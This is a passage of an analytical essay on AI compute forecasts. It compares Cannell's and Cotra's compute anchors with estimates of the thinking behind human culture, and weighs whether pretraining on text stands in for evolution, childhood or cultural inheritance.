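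### Cannell's version of the lifetime anchor

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and machine learning, made a forecast in 2022 that treats inheritance as free in this sense. His model has one main variable, which he calls cumulative optimisation power:

P = C × T

C is the computation a network does at each step of training, and T is the number of steps, so P is the total training compute. For an animal, P is the computation its brain does while the animal grows up. Cannell thinks the best brains and AI systems rank roughly the same in capability as in P. This holds only if their designs are flexible and efficient and their capacity to store information is proportional to the amount of data they learn from.

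He worked out P for 17 examples, of which eight were brains or parts of brains and nine were AI systems. Some of his figures are:

| Learner | Training compute, in operations |
|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a nematode | 1e11 |
| Honey bee | 1e17 |
| Lizard | 1e19 |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 5e20 |
| Cat | 2e21 |
| Raven | 2e22 |
| VPT, which plays the video game Minecraft | 5e22 |
| GPT-3 | 3e23 |
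| Language areas of the human brain | 1e24 |
| Whole human brain | 1e25 |

His human figure is ten times Cotra's because he thinks it would take today's networks about 1e16 FLOP/s to match a brain.

Cannell sees the human brain as an ordinary primate brain, scaled up and trained for longer. Animals learn only from their own lives, while people also learn from their ancestors through language. He estimates that a person takes in about 1e16 bits through the senses by age 30 (1e7 bits per second from the eyes for 1e9 seconds). He puts the experience of all civilisation at about 1e27 bits, and an educated person draws on a highly compressed version of it. He argues that early humans became just capable enough to invent useful techniques and pass them on accurately, which started a feedback loop between brains and culture much like the one Henrich describes. From then on, the data available to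 each brain grew with the population.

Cannell therefore treats culture as better data and keeps the compute at one lifetime. He doesn't add the computation done by the learner's ancestors.

He extended the trend in the compute used for large training runs, allowing for chips approaching their physical limits. He estimated that AI would become about as capable as honey bees between 2012 and 2016, ravens between 2016 and 2024, and humans between 2026 and 2032. He put the chance of AGI by 2032 at 75%. He calculated that Nvidia's next chips could do 1e25 operations in less than 1,000 chip-years, for a few tens of millions of dollars. He didn't expect any particular run of that size to produce AGI, because the design, the training environment and the objective also have to be right. But he expected many attempts, and thought hardware was a tighter constraint than ideas. His forecast for human-level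 AI is still open.

Several readers disputed the comparisons with animals. An organiser of a Minecraft contest for AI objected to Cannell's statement that VPT played as well as expert humans, and Cannell changed it to say that VPT could make diamond tools. The organiser still rated VPT well below a cat and suspected it had memorised common human strategies. Another reader pointed to PaLM, a Google language model trained with 2.6e24 FLOP, which seemed far below human level. Cannell replied that PaLM was perhaps comparable to the language areas of a human brain, and that a large model might still lack the right design. This reply is consistent with his model but makes it hard to refute, because he can attribute almost any shortfall to design.

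The animal ranking is weaker support than it looks. Cannell imagined a committee of experts ranking the brains, and most people would agree with the order he expected. But by his own figures, ranking the worm, bee, lizard, cat, raven and human by synapse count alone gives the same order, even though it ignores how long they train.

The more serious problem for estimating the value of culture is that P doesn't include culture. A forager of 50,000 years ago and a modern engineer have about the same P, yet the engineer can do many things the forager couldn't. Cannell has to attribute the difference to the data they learned from. He does the same with the long-finned pilot whale, which has more than twice as many neurons in its cortex as a human and may have more synapses in total. He points out that it matures sooner, and that the open ocean gives it little to learn from and few chances to use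 tools. That may be true, but then 1e25 corresponds to human-level ability only if the learner has data comparable to a human's.

Cannell describes the 1e27 bits as what humanity has experienced or thought and then recorded, but the figure is about 1e16 bits per person multiplied by 1e11 people, which counts everything anyone ever saw. Hardly any of that was recorded. He also estimates that a person takes in about three billion words by the age of 30, or roughly 6e10 bits, so people must have discarded nearly all of the 1e27. Learners lose nothing by this, because they don't need to see everything other people saw. But it means that the value of a cultural inheritance lies in what earlier people chose to keep, and its size in bits is a poor guide to what it took to produce.

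### What written text leaves out

Developers can give a machine only the parts of culture that they can put into a form it can learn from. A written recipe for bitter cassava can list the scraping, grating and washing, but it is much harder to write down how the pulp feels when it is ready or how hard to squeeze it. These are part of the cook's tacit skill, the know-how that people have but can't fully put into words. Unlike someone with only the recipe, a girl who learns beside an experienced cook can watch the cook's hands, try it herself and have her mistakes corrected immediately.

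Cotra lists knot-tying, gluing and folding among the factory jobs that have been hard for conventional robotics because of frequent small variations. Workers adjust to these variations by hand and eye, and few write down how.

The lifetime anchor's 1e24 FLOP already includes practice, such as a child's years of dropping things, mispronouncing words and getting sums wrong. A machine that practises about as much as a child therefore needs no extra compute for it. It needs more only if it has to discover by trial what a teacher would have shown the child.

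Developers can reduce that extra compute by training on other records, such as video. OpenAI trained VPT on 70,000 hours of video of people playing Minecraft, or about eight years of continuous play. It then improved VPT with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and gets rewards for success. Cannell noted that most human players also learn to make diamond tools from videos rather than working it out on their own.

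In 2020, Cotra described a similar route for customer-service calls. Developers would first train a model on general internet text to teach it language, then on transcripts of real calls to show it how people do the job. Once the model was taking calls, perhaps with a person ready to step in, they would keep improving it with ratings from customers or supervisors, which would provide some of the feedback a teacher would. Even for this fairly routine job, her plan depends on people supplying more than the existing written record.

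The compute needed to replace the missing part of the cultural inheritance depends on how a developer replaces it. Suppose a trade relies on unrecorded know-how that took the equivalent of 1,000 lifetimes of thought to develop. Recreating it all at a brain's efficiency would take a machine 1e27 FLOP, a thousand times the lifetime anchor. But if the trade still has living practitioners, it would usually be easier to film them or pay them to correct the machine, which would take mostly human time rather than compute. The gaps in the inheritance are a fair reason to put some more weight on values above 1e24 FLOP, though nobody has measured how large those gaps are.

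### The compute behind culture

A developer who wanted machines to produce human culture from nothing couldn't use any of these records. A rough calculation shows how much thinking people have done so far.

The usual estimate of how many people have ever lived comes from the Population Reference Bureau (PRB), a demographic research organisation. PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* gives about 117 billion births up to 2022, starting from two people in 190,000 BCE. Its projection adds fewer than two billion more by 2035, so the rounded figure will hold for some time. With the same billion seconds and the same brain as in the lifetime anchor:

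1.17e11 people × 1e9 seconds × 1e15 FLOP/s ≈ 1e35 FLOP

This is 11 orders of magnitude above one lifetime and six below the evolution anchor.

Bostrom made a similar calculation in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), when he asked whether a future civilisation would have enough computing power to simulate its ancestors. He estimated that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take between 1e33 and 1e36 operations. Carlsmith's wider range for the brain's compute would put the total between 1e33 and 1e37.

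The number of births matters much less. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, which has the same title as PRB's article, reports two other calculations, both starting about 50,000 years ago. One fits a growth curve to each period and gives 93 billion. The other, which a teacher's pupils devised, uses simple averages and gives more than 140 billion. Including earlier human species wouldn't change much either. A constant population of one million over a further million years would add about 3e34 FLOP, even if their brains had been as large as ours.

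Most people in history died young, so a billion seconds each, or about 32 years, might seem far too generous. Fabiano and Clare (2023), in *The scope of human experience*, combined PRB's births with estimates of life expectancy for each period. They got 3.7 trillion years of life, or about 31 years per person, which leaves the total at 1e35. (Up to 15% of those years belong to people now alive, who haven't lived all of them yet.)

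PRB assumes much shorter lives, averaging about ten years for most of history. Fabiano and Clare consider this implausible, because hunter-gatherers in recent studies live for more than 30 years on average. With PRB's lifespans, their total falls to 2.5 trillion years. But their higher total combines longer lives with PRB's birth rate, which is 80 births a year for every 1,000 people up to 1 CE. A population can have that many births without growing quickly only if lives are short, at around 12 years, so lengthening the lives without lowering the birth rate in effect roughly doubles the ancient population. A safer method is to add up the number of people alive in each year. *The funnel of human experience* (2018), a blog post, does this from 50,000 BCE and gets 1.65 trillion years, or about 5e34 FLOP. So allowing for short lives lowers the total by a factor of about two at most.

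Children contribute few discoveries, so their years could also be excluded. In Fabiano and Clare's figures for hunter-gatherers, 40% of people die before age 15. About a third of all years lived fall before that age, and removing them would still leave the total between 3e34 and 8e34.

Counting only the thinking that contributed to culture reduces the estimate much further. Most brain activity goes to seeing, moving, and dealing with everyday matters. If we guess that 1% of the total produced the knowledge that people now pass on, the estimate falls to 1e33 FLOP. A guess of one part in 10,000, the fraction Pope assumed for what each generation's learning adds to culture, gives 1e31 FLOP, equivalent to the full lifetimes of about 12 million people.

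| What is counted | FLOP |
|---|---|
| One lifetime | 1e24 |
| Everyone ever born, at 1e9 seconds each | 1e35 |
| 2.5 trillion years of life (PRB's lifespans) | 8e34 |
| 1.65 trillion years of life (*The funnel of human experience*) | 5e34 |
| 1% of everyone's thought | 1e33 |
| One part in 10,000 of everyone's thought | 1e31 |
| Evolution anchor | 1e41 |

Even the lowest of these estimates for culture is ten million times the lifetime anchor. For the estimate to be as low as 1e27, Cotra's adjusted lifetime figure, the thinking of about 1,000 people would have to be enough to produce everything humanity knows. That is very hard to believe at human efficiency, though a mind much better than ours at reasoning might manage with that little compute.

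### Why 1e35 is not the price of replacing culture

A developer who could coordinate the work better would need less compute than the total, because some of the total is duplicated work. Every child works out how to walk and what words mean, and farmers in many places have solved the same problems without hearing of each other. Modern research also overlaps. *The funnel of human experience* cites a report that 90% of all the people who ever earned a PhD are alive now, which means that most scientific thinking happens in parallel. Researchers who work at the same time often can't build on each other's results, and sometimes they make the same discovery twice.

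Much of the rest left no trace, because people forgot good ideas, died before they could teach them, or did a lot of thinking that led nowhere. But some failures were useful because others learned from them what to avoid, so a developer couldn't leave them all out.

The total also ignores the order in which people did their thinking. If 117 billion infants grew up at the same moment, each alone with a machine that fed them and never spoke, their brains would have done the same 1e35 FLOP after 32 years, but they would have produced no calculus and probably no language. The real total was spread over thousands of generations, each of which could build on what the last one left. By Fabiano and Clare's figures, people living before 8000 BCE account for about 9% of all years of life, or 1e34 FLOP. The period since 1850 accounts for about 21%, or 2e34 FLOP, and it produced most of modern science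 and engineering. Twice the computation can hardly explain that difference in output. Inherited knowledge is the more obvious explanation, since Wolpert and Harper describe early humans as having essentially the same cognitive potential as people today.

In *The Computational Power of a Human Society*, Wolpert and Harper (2025) treat a society as a computer and its culture as the stored instructions, such as rules, recipes and blueprints. Because these are hard to measure, they suggest using the variety of occupations as a stand-in, since an occupation resembles a set of programs for dealing with other people and the environment. They present this as a research agenda. Counting occupations might eventually show how much a society knows, but there is no obvious way to convert the count into the FLOP it took to develop those occupations, so it can't replace the guesses of 1% and one part in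 10,000.

The 1e35 estimate is too low if machines think less efficiently than brains do. If they needed a thousand times as much computation as brains, the factor Cotra allows for, the total would be 1e38.

Some knowledge also came from trials in the physical world, which no amount of thinking could replace. Badly prepared cassava causes harm slowly, and people with faster brains would have had to wait just as long for the symptoms. Farmers also had to wait for a dry year to learn whether a new crop would survive one.

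To run these trials in simulation, somebody would already have to know the science that determines their results. For simulated people to discover that cassava releases cyanide, for example, the program has to contain the relevant chemistry. Bostrom thought that simulating an environment would take little compute compared with simulating people's brains, because the computer could leave out microscopic detail until somebody looked, but that works only if the sole aim is to keep the inhabitants from noticing anything wrong. Go is easier to simulate, since programs trained without human games need only its short set of rules. For most of culture, a developer starting from nothing would need laboratories, fields and a lot of time as well as compute.

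So 1e35 is best taken as the scale of the thinking people did while culture grew. It is good evidence that one lifetime's computation, at human efficiency, would fall far short of producing culture from nothing, but poor evidence of how much computation the work would take if it were organised differently.

### Adding to what people know

Machines that inherit human culture and then extend it need much less compute. A scientist who makes a discovery uses at most one lifetime of brain activity, plus everything earlier people passed on. AGI has to be able to do what a person can, including make discoveries at about the same rate. So the need to add knowledge doesn't justify raising the estimate of training compute above that for a mind that inherits the culture.

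Text may teach research skills less well than it teaches routine work. Published results usually omit most of the failed attempts and the sense of which problems are worth trying. Young researchers learn these things by working with older ones. A machine that had only the finished papers might need more practice of its own.

Inherited knowledge can also make new discoveries easier. Early toolmakers who fixed stone points to wooden shafts needed bindings or glue, which they often made from plants. A group that already knew many plants, perhaps as food or medicine, was more likely to know one that would work. The average amount of thought behind past discoveries, even if anyone could calculate it, would therefore be a poor guide to how much the next one will take. Some may need very little, and others more than anyone has yet given them.

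The total cost depends on how much new knowledge people want, and most of it comes after training. Once developers have trained one capable model, they can copy it, whereas every human researcher has to grow up separately. A thousand researchers represent 1e27 FLOP of growing up. A thousand copies of a model need only one training run. If each copy ran at the speed of a brain for ten years, their work would take:

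1e3 copies × 3e8 seconds × 1e15 FLOP/s = 3e26 FLOP

Cotra's transformative AI would probably have to produce a lot of new knowledge, since it has to speed up economic growth about tenfold. Her anchors include only the compute needed to train the model, not the compute its copies use afterwards. A million copies running for ten years would use 3e29 FLOP, 300,000 times the lifetime anchor.

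## Does training on text stand in for evolution, childhood or cultural inheritance?

A person inherits genes, grows up and learns from other people, while a language model starts as a network of random numbers and trains on trillions of words of text. To compare pretraining with the lifetime or evolution anchor, a forecaster has to decide which part of human development it replaces. The choice matters because a training run of 1e25 FLOP equals ten lifetimes of brain activity but only one part in 1e16 of the evolution anchor. People who build and study these models have compared pretraining to evolution, to childhood and to cultural inheritance.

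### Evolution

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, calls pretraining "crappy evolution". A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of being born, far too soon to have learned how, so evolution must have supplied the ability. Karpathy doesn't know how to rerun evolution, but engineers can train a network to imitate internet documents, which gives it enough built in for other kinds of training to work.

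At OpenAI, before large language models, he worked on a program that had to learn to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse without this starting point. A program that starts with no useful abilities hits keys more or less at random, and rewards come too rarely for it to learn. Developers now build such programs on top of a language model.

Patel objected that evolution can't have given us knowledge in the way pretraining gives it to a model, because a genome is too small. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, had worked out how small. Human DNA has about three billion letters, and since there are four possible letters, each carries two bits:

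3e9 letters × 2 bits = 6e9 bits, or 750 megabytes

Zador rounds this up to about a gigabyte. *Lost in translation*, which does the same sum, likens the total to the contents of an old compact disc. A brain's wiring needs far more. With 1e11 neurons to choose from, it takes about 37 bits to say where one synapse leads:

1e14 synapses × 37 bits = 3.7e15 bits

Listing a brain's connections would take about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold, even if the whole genome were devoted to the brain. Even at one bit per synapse, it would take 17,000 times as much. So genes can only supply rules for making connections, just as the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to build a grid of any size.

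Pretraining has no such bottleneck. A model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes, nearly 200 times the genome's limit. Karpathy accepted much of the objection. In his view, pretraining both fills the network with facts and builds general machinery for spotting and continuing patterns, including the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt. Only the machinery resembles what evolution provides. He suspects that the facts hold models back, because models rely on them and do badly on problems unlike anything on the internet. He would like to remove most of the facts and keep what he calls the cognitive core.

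Zador's group has tested how much ability a small genome can encode. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) trained a network of about 600,000 connections to recognise handwritten digits, along with a "genome", a second network of about 2,000 parameters that generated those connections. A network built from this genome recognised 94% of new digits before any training of its own, compared with 10% for a random network and about 98% for a fully trained one. On colour photographs, which are harder, a genome 92 times smaller than its network gave 76% accuracy before training, compared with 89% after full training.

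The networks started further along the same learning curve, but they did not learn any faster. A genome made for digits even made a network slightly slower at learning to recognise clothing. These results support Karpathy's zebra example, because they show that a little information can carry a lot of inborn skill. They don't support the idea that evolution mainly provided a better way of learning, but they are a weak test of it, because Shuvaev and colleagues selected their genomes for performance at birth and not for speed of learning.

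If pretraining does replace evolution, the compute needed is far below the upper bound of 1e41 FLOP, because evolution had already shaped the brains of the people who wrote the text, and a network that imitates them can get some of evolution's results without repeating the search. But pretraining would then produce only the equivalent of a newborn. The developer would still have to train the model through a lifetime of learning, which takes 1e24 FLOP at human efficiency and 1e27 with Cotra's allowance.

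Some of what evolution provides may also be hard to get from text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave Patel an example in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). He had read about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever takes this as a sign that evolution gave people a sense of how well things are going, and that they need it to act sensibly. He thought a model might pick up something similar from pretraining, but he wasn't sure.

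### Childhood

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a training run corresponds to learning within a lifetime, not to evolution. He compares the adult to the trained program and the genome to the code, which engineers write in place of evolution.

The first of his two arguments about compute is that automated search suits programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated for anyone to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. It suits learning algorithms poorly, because they take weeks to run on expensive computers and rest on a few simple principles that people can work out. He says people designed every well-known learning algorithm themselves.

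The other argument is that a search like evolution's may take too long, because it has to let each candidate grow up before judging it. If growing up takes months, even on fast computers, developers can judge only a handful of candidates in the years they have, and would get perhaps a few dozen bits of information from them. That is enough to adjust some settings in an existing design, but far too little to find a new kind of learner from scratch.

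Byrnes illustrated his scheme with a program that plays Pac-Man, and he was reluctant to extend it to language models. People never stop learning, and they use the same process to follow a lesson as to solve a problem at work. GPT-3's parameters stop changing when its training ends. After that, the model can use new information only while it fits in the context window, the text the model can take into account at once. Even a window of a million tokens would hold less than four days of non-stop reading at the speed Cotra assumed. Byrnes doubted that bigger versions of GPT-3 would become AGI. If they did, he expected it would be because developers had found a way for them to keep learning during use.

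In his scheme, training is a childhood, but saying that pretraining on text is one goes a step further. Patel suggested a version of this to Sutskever, saying that people produce little of economic value for their first 15 years or so but are coming to understand the world, and that perhaps a model does the same when it reads the internet. Sutskever saw some resemblance but also a big difference, in that a 15-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less, yet knows it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes that models make.

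On the childhood view, the lifetime anchor is the right comparison for a training run, and researchers' time and failed experiments replace the evolution anchor. If a run uses well over 1e24 FLOP and the resulting model still can't do what an adult can, either the learning algorithm is worse than the brain's or something else is missing. The anchor could also be wrong, since Sutskever allowed that neurons may do more computation than people think.

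The missing piece may be the set of rewards. The magazine Asterisk describes Byrnes's later theory that the brain has two parts. One starts life with almost no knowledge and learns from experience. The other is mostly fixed by genes and determines what counts as a reward, so that young children attend to faces and voices and young squirrels to acorns. The theory has some anatomical support, since neuroscientists who catalogued the cells of the mouse brain found a disproportionate number of the distinct types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes places most of the fixed part. A developer who copies only the learning part has to design the rewards, and neither anchor shows how much trial and error that will take.

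### Cultural inheritance

A third view is that a large model is a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, and that it is a mistake to look for a growing mind in it. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They group large models with writing, print and libraries. They also compare them to markets, where a price summarizes what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and anyone can use it without understanding the details. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

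Cosma Shalizi (2025), one of the four authors, wrote more bluntly on his website that language models are a new form of information retrieval more than they are minds. He and Henry Farrell defended the same position in *AI as Social Technology* (2026).

Farrell and colleagues don't estimate compute, but if they are right, training on text only condenses the record of what people have already discovered. More compute would improve that condensed record, but no multiple of the evolution or lifetime anchor would turn the model into an agent that tests its own beliefs and chooses its own goals. The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation a human brain does while developing those abilities, so training a text model with the same amount would prove very little.

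The claim about agents is the weaker of the two. By October 2025, Karpathy was using Claude and Codex as agents every day, although he said they still felt like schoolchildren. The claim about where the knowledge comes from doesn't depend on the one about agents. A program can act on its own even if nearly all its knowledge came from people, just as the engineer with the calculus textbook can.

Henrich was cautious when Patel asked whether AI would be a far better cultural learner than people. Patel argued that AIs can copy everything they know instead of teaching it, and can in effect meet everybody at once. Henrich agreed that this could greatly expand the "collective brain", his term for the pool of people who share and recombine ideas. But he pointed out that many innovations began as copying mistakes, and that chance meetings matter too. Companies in Silicon Valley cite each other's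 patents more often when their employees go to the same coffee shops. He worried that a very uniform population of AIs would lose these accidents, and asked what developers would do when they ran out of training data. He also said he had no strong opinions about any of this.

His worries concern adding to culture rather than absorbing it. Karpathy made the same distinction when Patel raised Pope's point that AI training passes on knowledge without extra effort. He replied that models had inherited human culture but had none of their own, since no model was yet writing books for other models to read.

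### 160,000 years of reading

A real dataset makes the differences easier to see. Patel mentioned that Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Cotra equated GPT-3's 300 billion tokens with about 100 lifetimes of reading, or roughly 3,200 years. This works out at three tokens a second with no breaks for sleep. Llama 3 had 50 times as much text:

50 × 3,200 years = 160,000 years, or 5,000 lifetimes

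Someone who read for two hours a day would need 60,000 lifetimes. A larger dataset would raise these figures in proportion.

If this was a childhood, it was an absurdly inefficient one. But the anchors count operations, not words, and there the picture is quite different. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, by a common rule of thumb. For the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters:

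6 × 7e10 parameters × 1.5e13 tokens ≈ 6e24 FLOP

Training the model took about six lifetimes' worth of compute. A human brain would use 5,000 lifetimes' worth, or 5e27 FLOP, to read the same text, because it does about 800 times as much computation per token, though much of that goes to things other than reading. So a forecaster shouldn't multiply the lifetime anchor by 5,000 to account for the amount of data, since that multiple would apply only to a model that did as much computation per token as a brain does.

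The 160,000 years of reading by one person is less than 0.03% of the 600 million years since the first neurons, and evolution drew on the experience of countless animals. So the amount of training data isn't surprising if training stands in for evolution. The comparison doesn't explain as well how much the model retained. A genome can hold at most 6e9 bits. Llama 3 trained on 2,500 tokens for each of those bits, and it stored nearly 200 times as much information as a genome can hold. A good part of the training must therefore have gone into things that genes never supplied, and that part can't be a substitute for evolution.

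On the cultural view, it makes more sense to count the people who wrote the training text than the lifetimes it would take to read it. A person who writes 1,000 words a day for 30 years produces about 11 million words. At three-quarters of a word per token, 15 trillion tokens is what about a million such people would write, and their brains would do around 1e30 FLOP in that time. The 5,000 lifetimes of reading also no longer look like simple waste, because nobody has to read a whole library to become a competent adult, and some of the extra text gives the model a breadth of knowledge that no human has. Sutskever made a related point to Patel, that pretraining makes a model better at almost everything at once, while a person has a base of skills, lacks a huge amount of knowledge, and learns what a job requires.

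### Combining them, and telling them apart

Training on text can stand in for evolution, childhood and cultural inheritance at the same time. Zador wrote in 2019 that training a network has to reproduce both what evolution learned and what an animal learns in its lifetime, and that "supervised evolution" would be about as good a name for it as "supervised learning". Sutskever likewise said that pretraining is an attempt to do both, though he doesn't think it has a true human counterpart. Training on text also passes on culture, because most of the facts in the text are things people worked out and handed down.

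A developer does one training run, whatever it replaces, so it would be wrong to add together the evolution anchor, the lifetime anchor and the compute behind culture. It is more useful to ask what the developer still has to provide after the run. For that purpose, the comparison with childhood seems the best guide to the amount of compute needed, because the lifetime anchor and the run's compute are both measures of what a learner needs to take in what others already know. The comparison with evolution is a better guide to why later training works so much better on top of a language model than from scratch.

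If developers built Karpathy's cognitive core, a small model that knows few facts but reasons and learns as well as a large one, it would show that pretraining yields a general starting point separable from the knowledge, as evolution does. If removing the facts always removed the ability too, the cultural view would look stronger. Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. A model that did equally well on problems with no precedent in its training text would be evidence against their view.

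Byrnes's example of a biology textbook suggests another test, which is whether a pretrained model can read a book on an unfamiliar subject once and still use what it learned months later. The subject has to be unfamiliar because a model that already knew the material could pass a quiz on the book without learning from it the way a student does. If a model passed this test, pretraining would have produced a learner, as evolution did. If it needed another round of training with thousands of examples instead, the learning would happen during training, as it does during a childhood.

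Sutskever's comparison with people would help interpret the result. Evolution may have prepared us for seeing and moving, which could be why teenagers can learn to drive in about ten hours. It can't have prepared us for algebra or programming, which are too recent. If people still learn those from far fewer examples than a model does, they probably have a better method of learning that pretraining hasn't replaced.

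All these tests depend on knowing what is new to the model. Sutskever finds it very hard to work out how a model relies on its pretraining data, and nobody can be sure that a subject is missing from 15 trillion tokens. The safest textbook would be about something invented for the test, such as the grammar of a made-up language.

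## How have forecasters handled training on humanity's accumulated text?

AGI forecasters generally expect developers to train on what people have written, but they disagree about what the text contributes. Some treat it only as data for a model to process, while others treat it as a shortcut that reduces the compute needed for training, or as a standard that the model has to match. Several forecasts leave it out. None of the main forecasts adds the compute that went into producing culture, including the thinking behind the text.

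### Cotra's formula

Cotra gave 65% of her probability to three hypotheses in which developers train a neural network that runs at about ten times the brain's rate. For these she calculated training compute as:

F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per second of experience, at human speed. P is the number of parameters, and K is a constant estimated from existing models. The model needs K × P^0.8 data points, so a tenfold increase in parameters requires about six times as many. H is the horizon length, the number of seconds of experience in each data point.

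Cotra centred F on 1e16 FLOP/s and P on 3e14 parameters. A comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, her 2022 revision of the forecast, puts the original report's median at 22 trillion data points. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the formula gives:

1e16 FLOP/s × 32 seconds × 2.2e13 data points = 7e30 FLOP

Her own median for short horizons is 1e31 FLOP.

| Hypothesis | Middle horizon length | Median training compute, in FLOP | Weight |
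|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 32 seconds | 1e31 | 20% |
| Medium horizon | 8.8 hours | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | About a year | 1e38 | 15% |

The same multiplication gives results within a factor of 15 of the two larger medians, which Cotra calculated from full probability distributions instead of single values. She gave another 10% of her weight to a hypothesis with a median of about 3e33 FLOP, in which the horizon is between one and 32 years but the model has only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

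In her interview with Filan, Cotra gave examples of how long a learner may have to wait for feedback. A language model gets feedback after every word it predicts. A program that plays StarCraft may learn only at the end of a ten-minute game whether it won. A student may spend an hour on a mathematics problem before checking the answer, and an animal may live for years before it reproduces or fails to.

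Cotra was reluctant to assume that future training would keep the short horizons of existing models. In 2015, programs that played Atari games were trained to optimize results over roughly the next seven seconds. By 2020, the horizon for programs that played Dota and StarCraft was five to ten minutes. She expected more useful tasks to need even longer horizons.

Her overall median is near the medium-horizon figure. If a forecaster moved all 65% to short horizons, the median would fall by about three orders of magnitude. In her model, then, text's effect on the horizon matters far more than a modest correction to the lifetime or evolution anchor.

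### How text shortens the horizon

The cassava recipe shows why inherited text might make such a difference. The people who developed it had to wait years for the effects of slow poisoning to appear. A model that predicts the recipe's text gets feedback after each word, even though the recipe contains what people took years to learn.

Cotra included imitating people among her ways to shorten the horizon, though she didn't discuss culture in these terms. Developers could train a model to imitate human experts until its transcripts are hard to tell from theirs. They could also have people reward actions that usually lead to good results later. Cotra compared this to small children, who brush their teeth because adults approve, long before they see any benefit. The children don't have to discover tooth decay themselves because the adults already know about it.

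She also suggested training a model on the short steps of reasoning that people put into words. A program could chain many of these steps together to reach a difficult decision, and developers could then train the model to produce the final answer directly. AlphaZero learned to play board games in a similar way, by searching ahead and then imitating the results of its search.

She thought models with short horizons could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of paid work. Programming was already an example in 2020. TabNine, a tool that suggests the next piece of code, had trained on about two million files that programmers had put online, and a similar Microsoft tool had trained on 1.2 billion lines of code. These models could get feedback without first completing whole software projects.

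The medians for long and short horizons in Cotra's model differ by seven orders of magnitude. This difference is the closest the model comes to estimating the value of inherited text, but attributing all of it to text would overstate text's contribution. Some tasks have short horizons anyway, and habits that a model learns on short tasks may carry over to long ones. Text also explains the difference only if it supplies whatever made the long horizon seem necessary.

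### The ability to learn

Cotra argued for long horizons because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as quickly as a person does. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of examples and needs far more examples than people do. Gradient descent had not improved dramatically in decades of use, so she doubted that researchers would soon write a learning method as good as the brain's.

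Developers might instead use meta-learning, in which gradient descent finds a network that has its own, better way of learning. To compare two similar candidates, they have to let each one learn for a while and then see which did better. Cotra thought natural selection had made this kind of comparison over generations that typically lasted months or years, so she took that length as a naive default for the horizon.

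She tested the idea on a smaller problem, which was to train a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person can. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a network with 3e9 parameters, somewhat bigger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's. Her formula gives about 6.5e10 data points for a network of that size:

3,600 seconds × 1e11 FLOP/s × 6.5e10 data points ≈ 2e25 FLOP

At 2020 prices this would have cost $200 million. Cotra wasn't surprised that nobody had spent so much on something with little commercial value. That meta-learning hadn't produced such a model by 2020 was therefore only weak evidence that it couldn't produce one.

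Text is a less obvious substitute for this ability than for the cassava recipe. A library mostly contains what people had learned by the time they wrote, with much less about how their minds changed as they learned it. A model could absorb many recipes and still be slow to learn a new one. The main uncertainty in applying Cotra's model to culture is whether predicting text also produces an efficient learner.

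She described three views of what happens when a model needs skills with different horizons. In the view most favourable to text, learning to predict what comes next builds up concepts that are useful almost everywhere, so the model needs only a little extra training to learn the remaining skills, and the horizon stays short.

On a less favourable view, some fixed share of the training must involve learning over months or years. If 1% of the data points each last a year, the average length is at least 1% of a year, or nearly four days. That is 10,000 times the middle of the short range, even if the other 99% of data points are single words.

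The remaining view is that skills transfer partially, so each longer timescale needs fewer examples than the one before. Cotra modelled this by giving a fraction *q* of the data to one-second tasks, the same fraction of what remained to ten-second tasks, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 4.4 years if *q* is 20% and 15 minutes if *q* is 80%. The compute estimates for these two values differ by a factor of about 150,000, and Cotra had no measurement of *q* to choose between them.

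She initially leaned toward the view that long tasks would dominate, but finished the report very uncertain. She told Filan she would put a lot more weight on short horizons if a model learned a certain kind of puzzle game with much less compute than an hour-long horizon implies. The game would take a skilled person about an hour and give no score or other hint before the solution.

Two years after the report, Cotra (2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. This moved her median from the early 2050s to about 2040. Her reasons included faster progress than she had expected, a lower bar for what counts as transformative, and more confidence that training with short horizons could be enough. The last reason gives inherited text a larger role, but she still didn't add a separate term for it.

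### Does a child get less data than a model?

Cotra's formula includes the number of data points but not who selected them. Readers of her 2022 update argued over whether this omission makes the comparison between people and models misleading.

One reader estimated that a person takes in about 1e15 bits through the senses in 30 years. Another asked how, if that is right, people could be more efficient learners than language models. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 6e12 bits at a generous 20 bits per token, so by this count the person had more than 150 times as much data.

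The first reader replied that most sensory data is repetitive and adds little per bit. After a few years of mainly looking, touching and listening, a person takes in perhaps 1e10 bits of language over several decades, which teachers and writers have chosen from a much larger stock. He thinks that learning about the physical world first makes this language easier to understand. The case of Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy and later became an author, suggests that only a limited part of this preparation has to come through sight and hearing.

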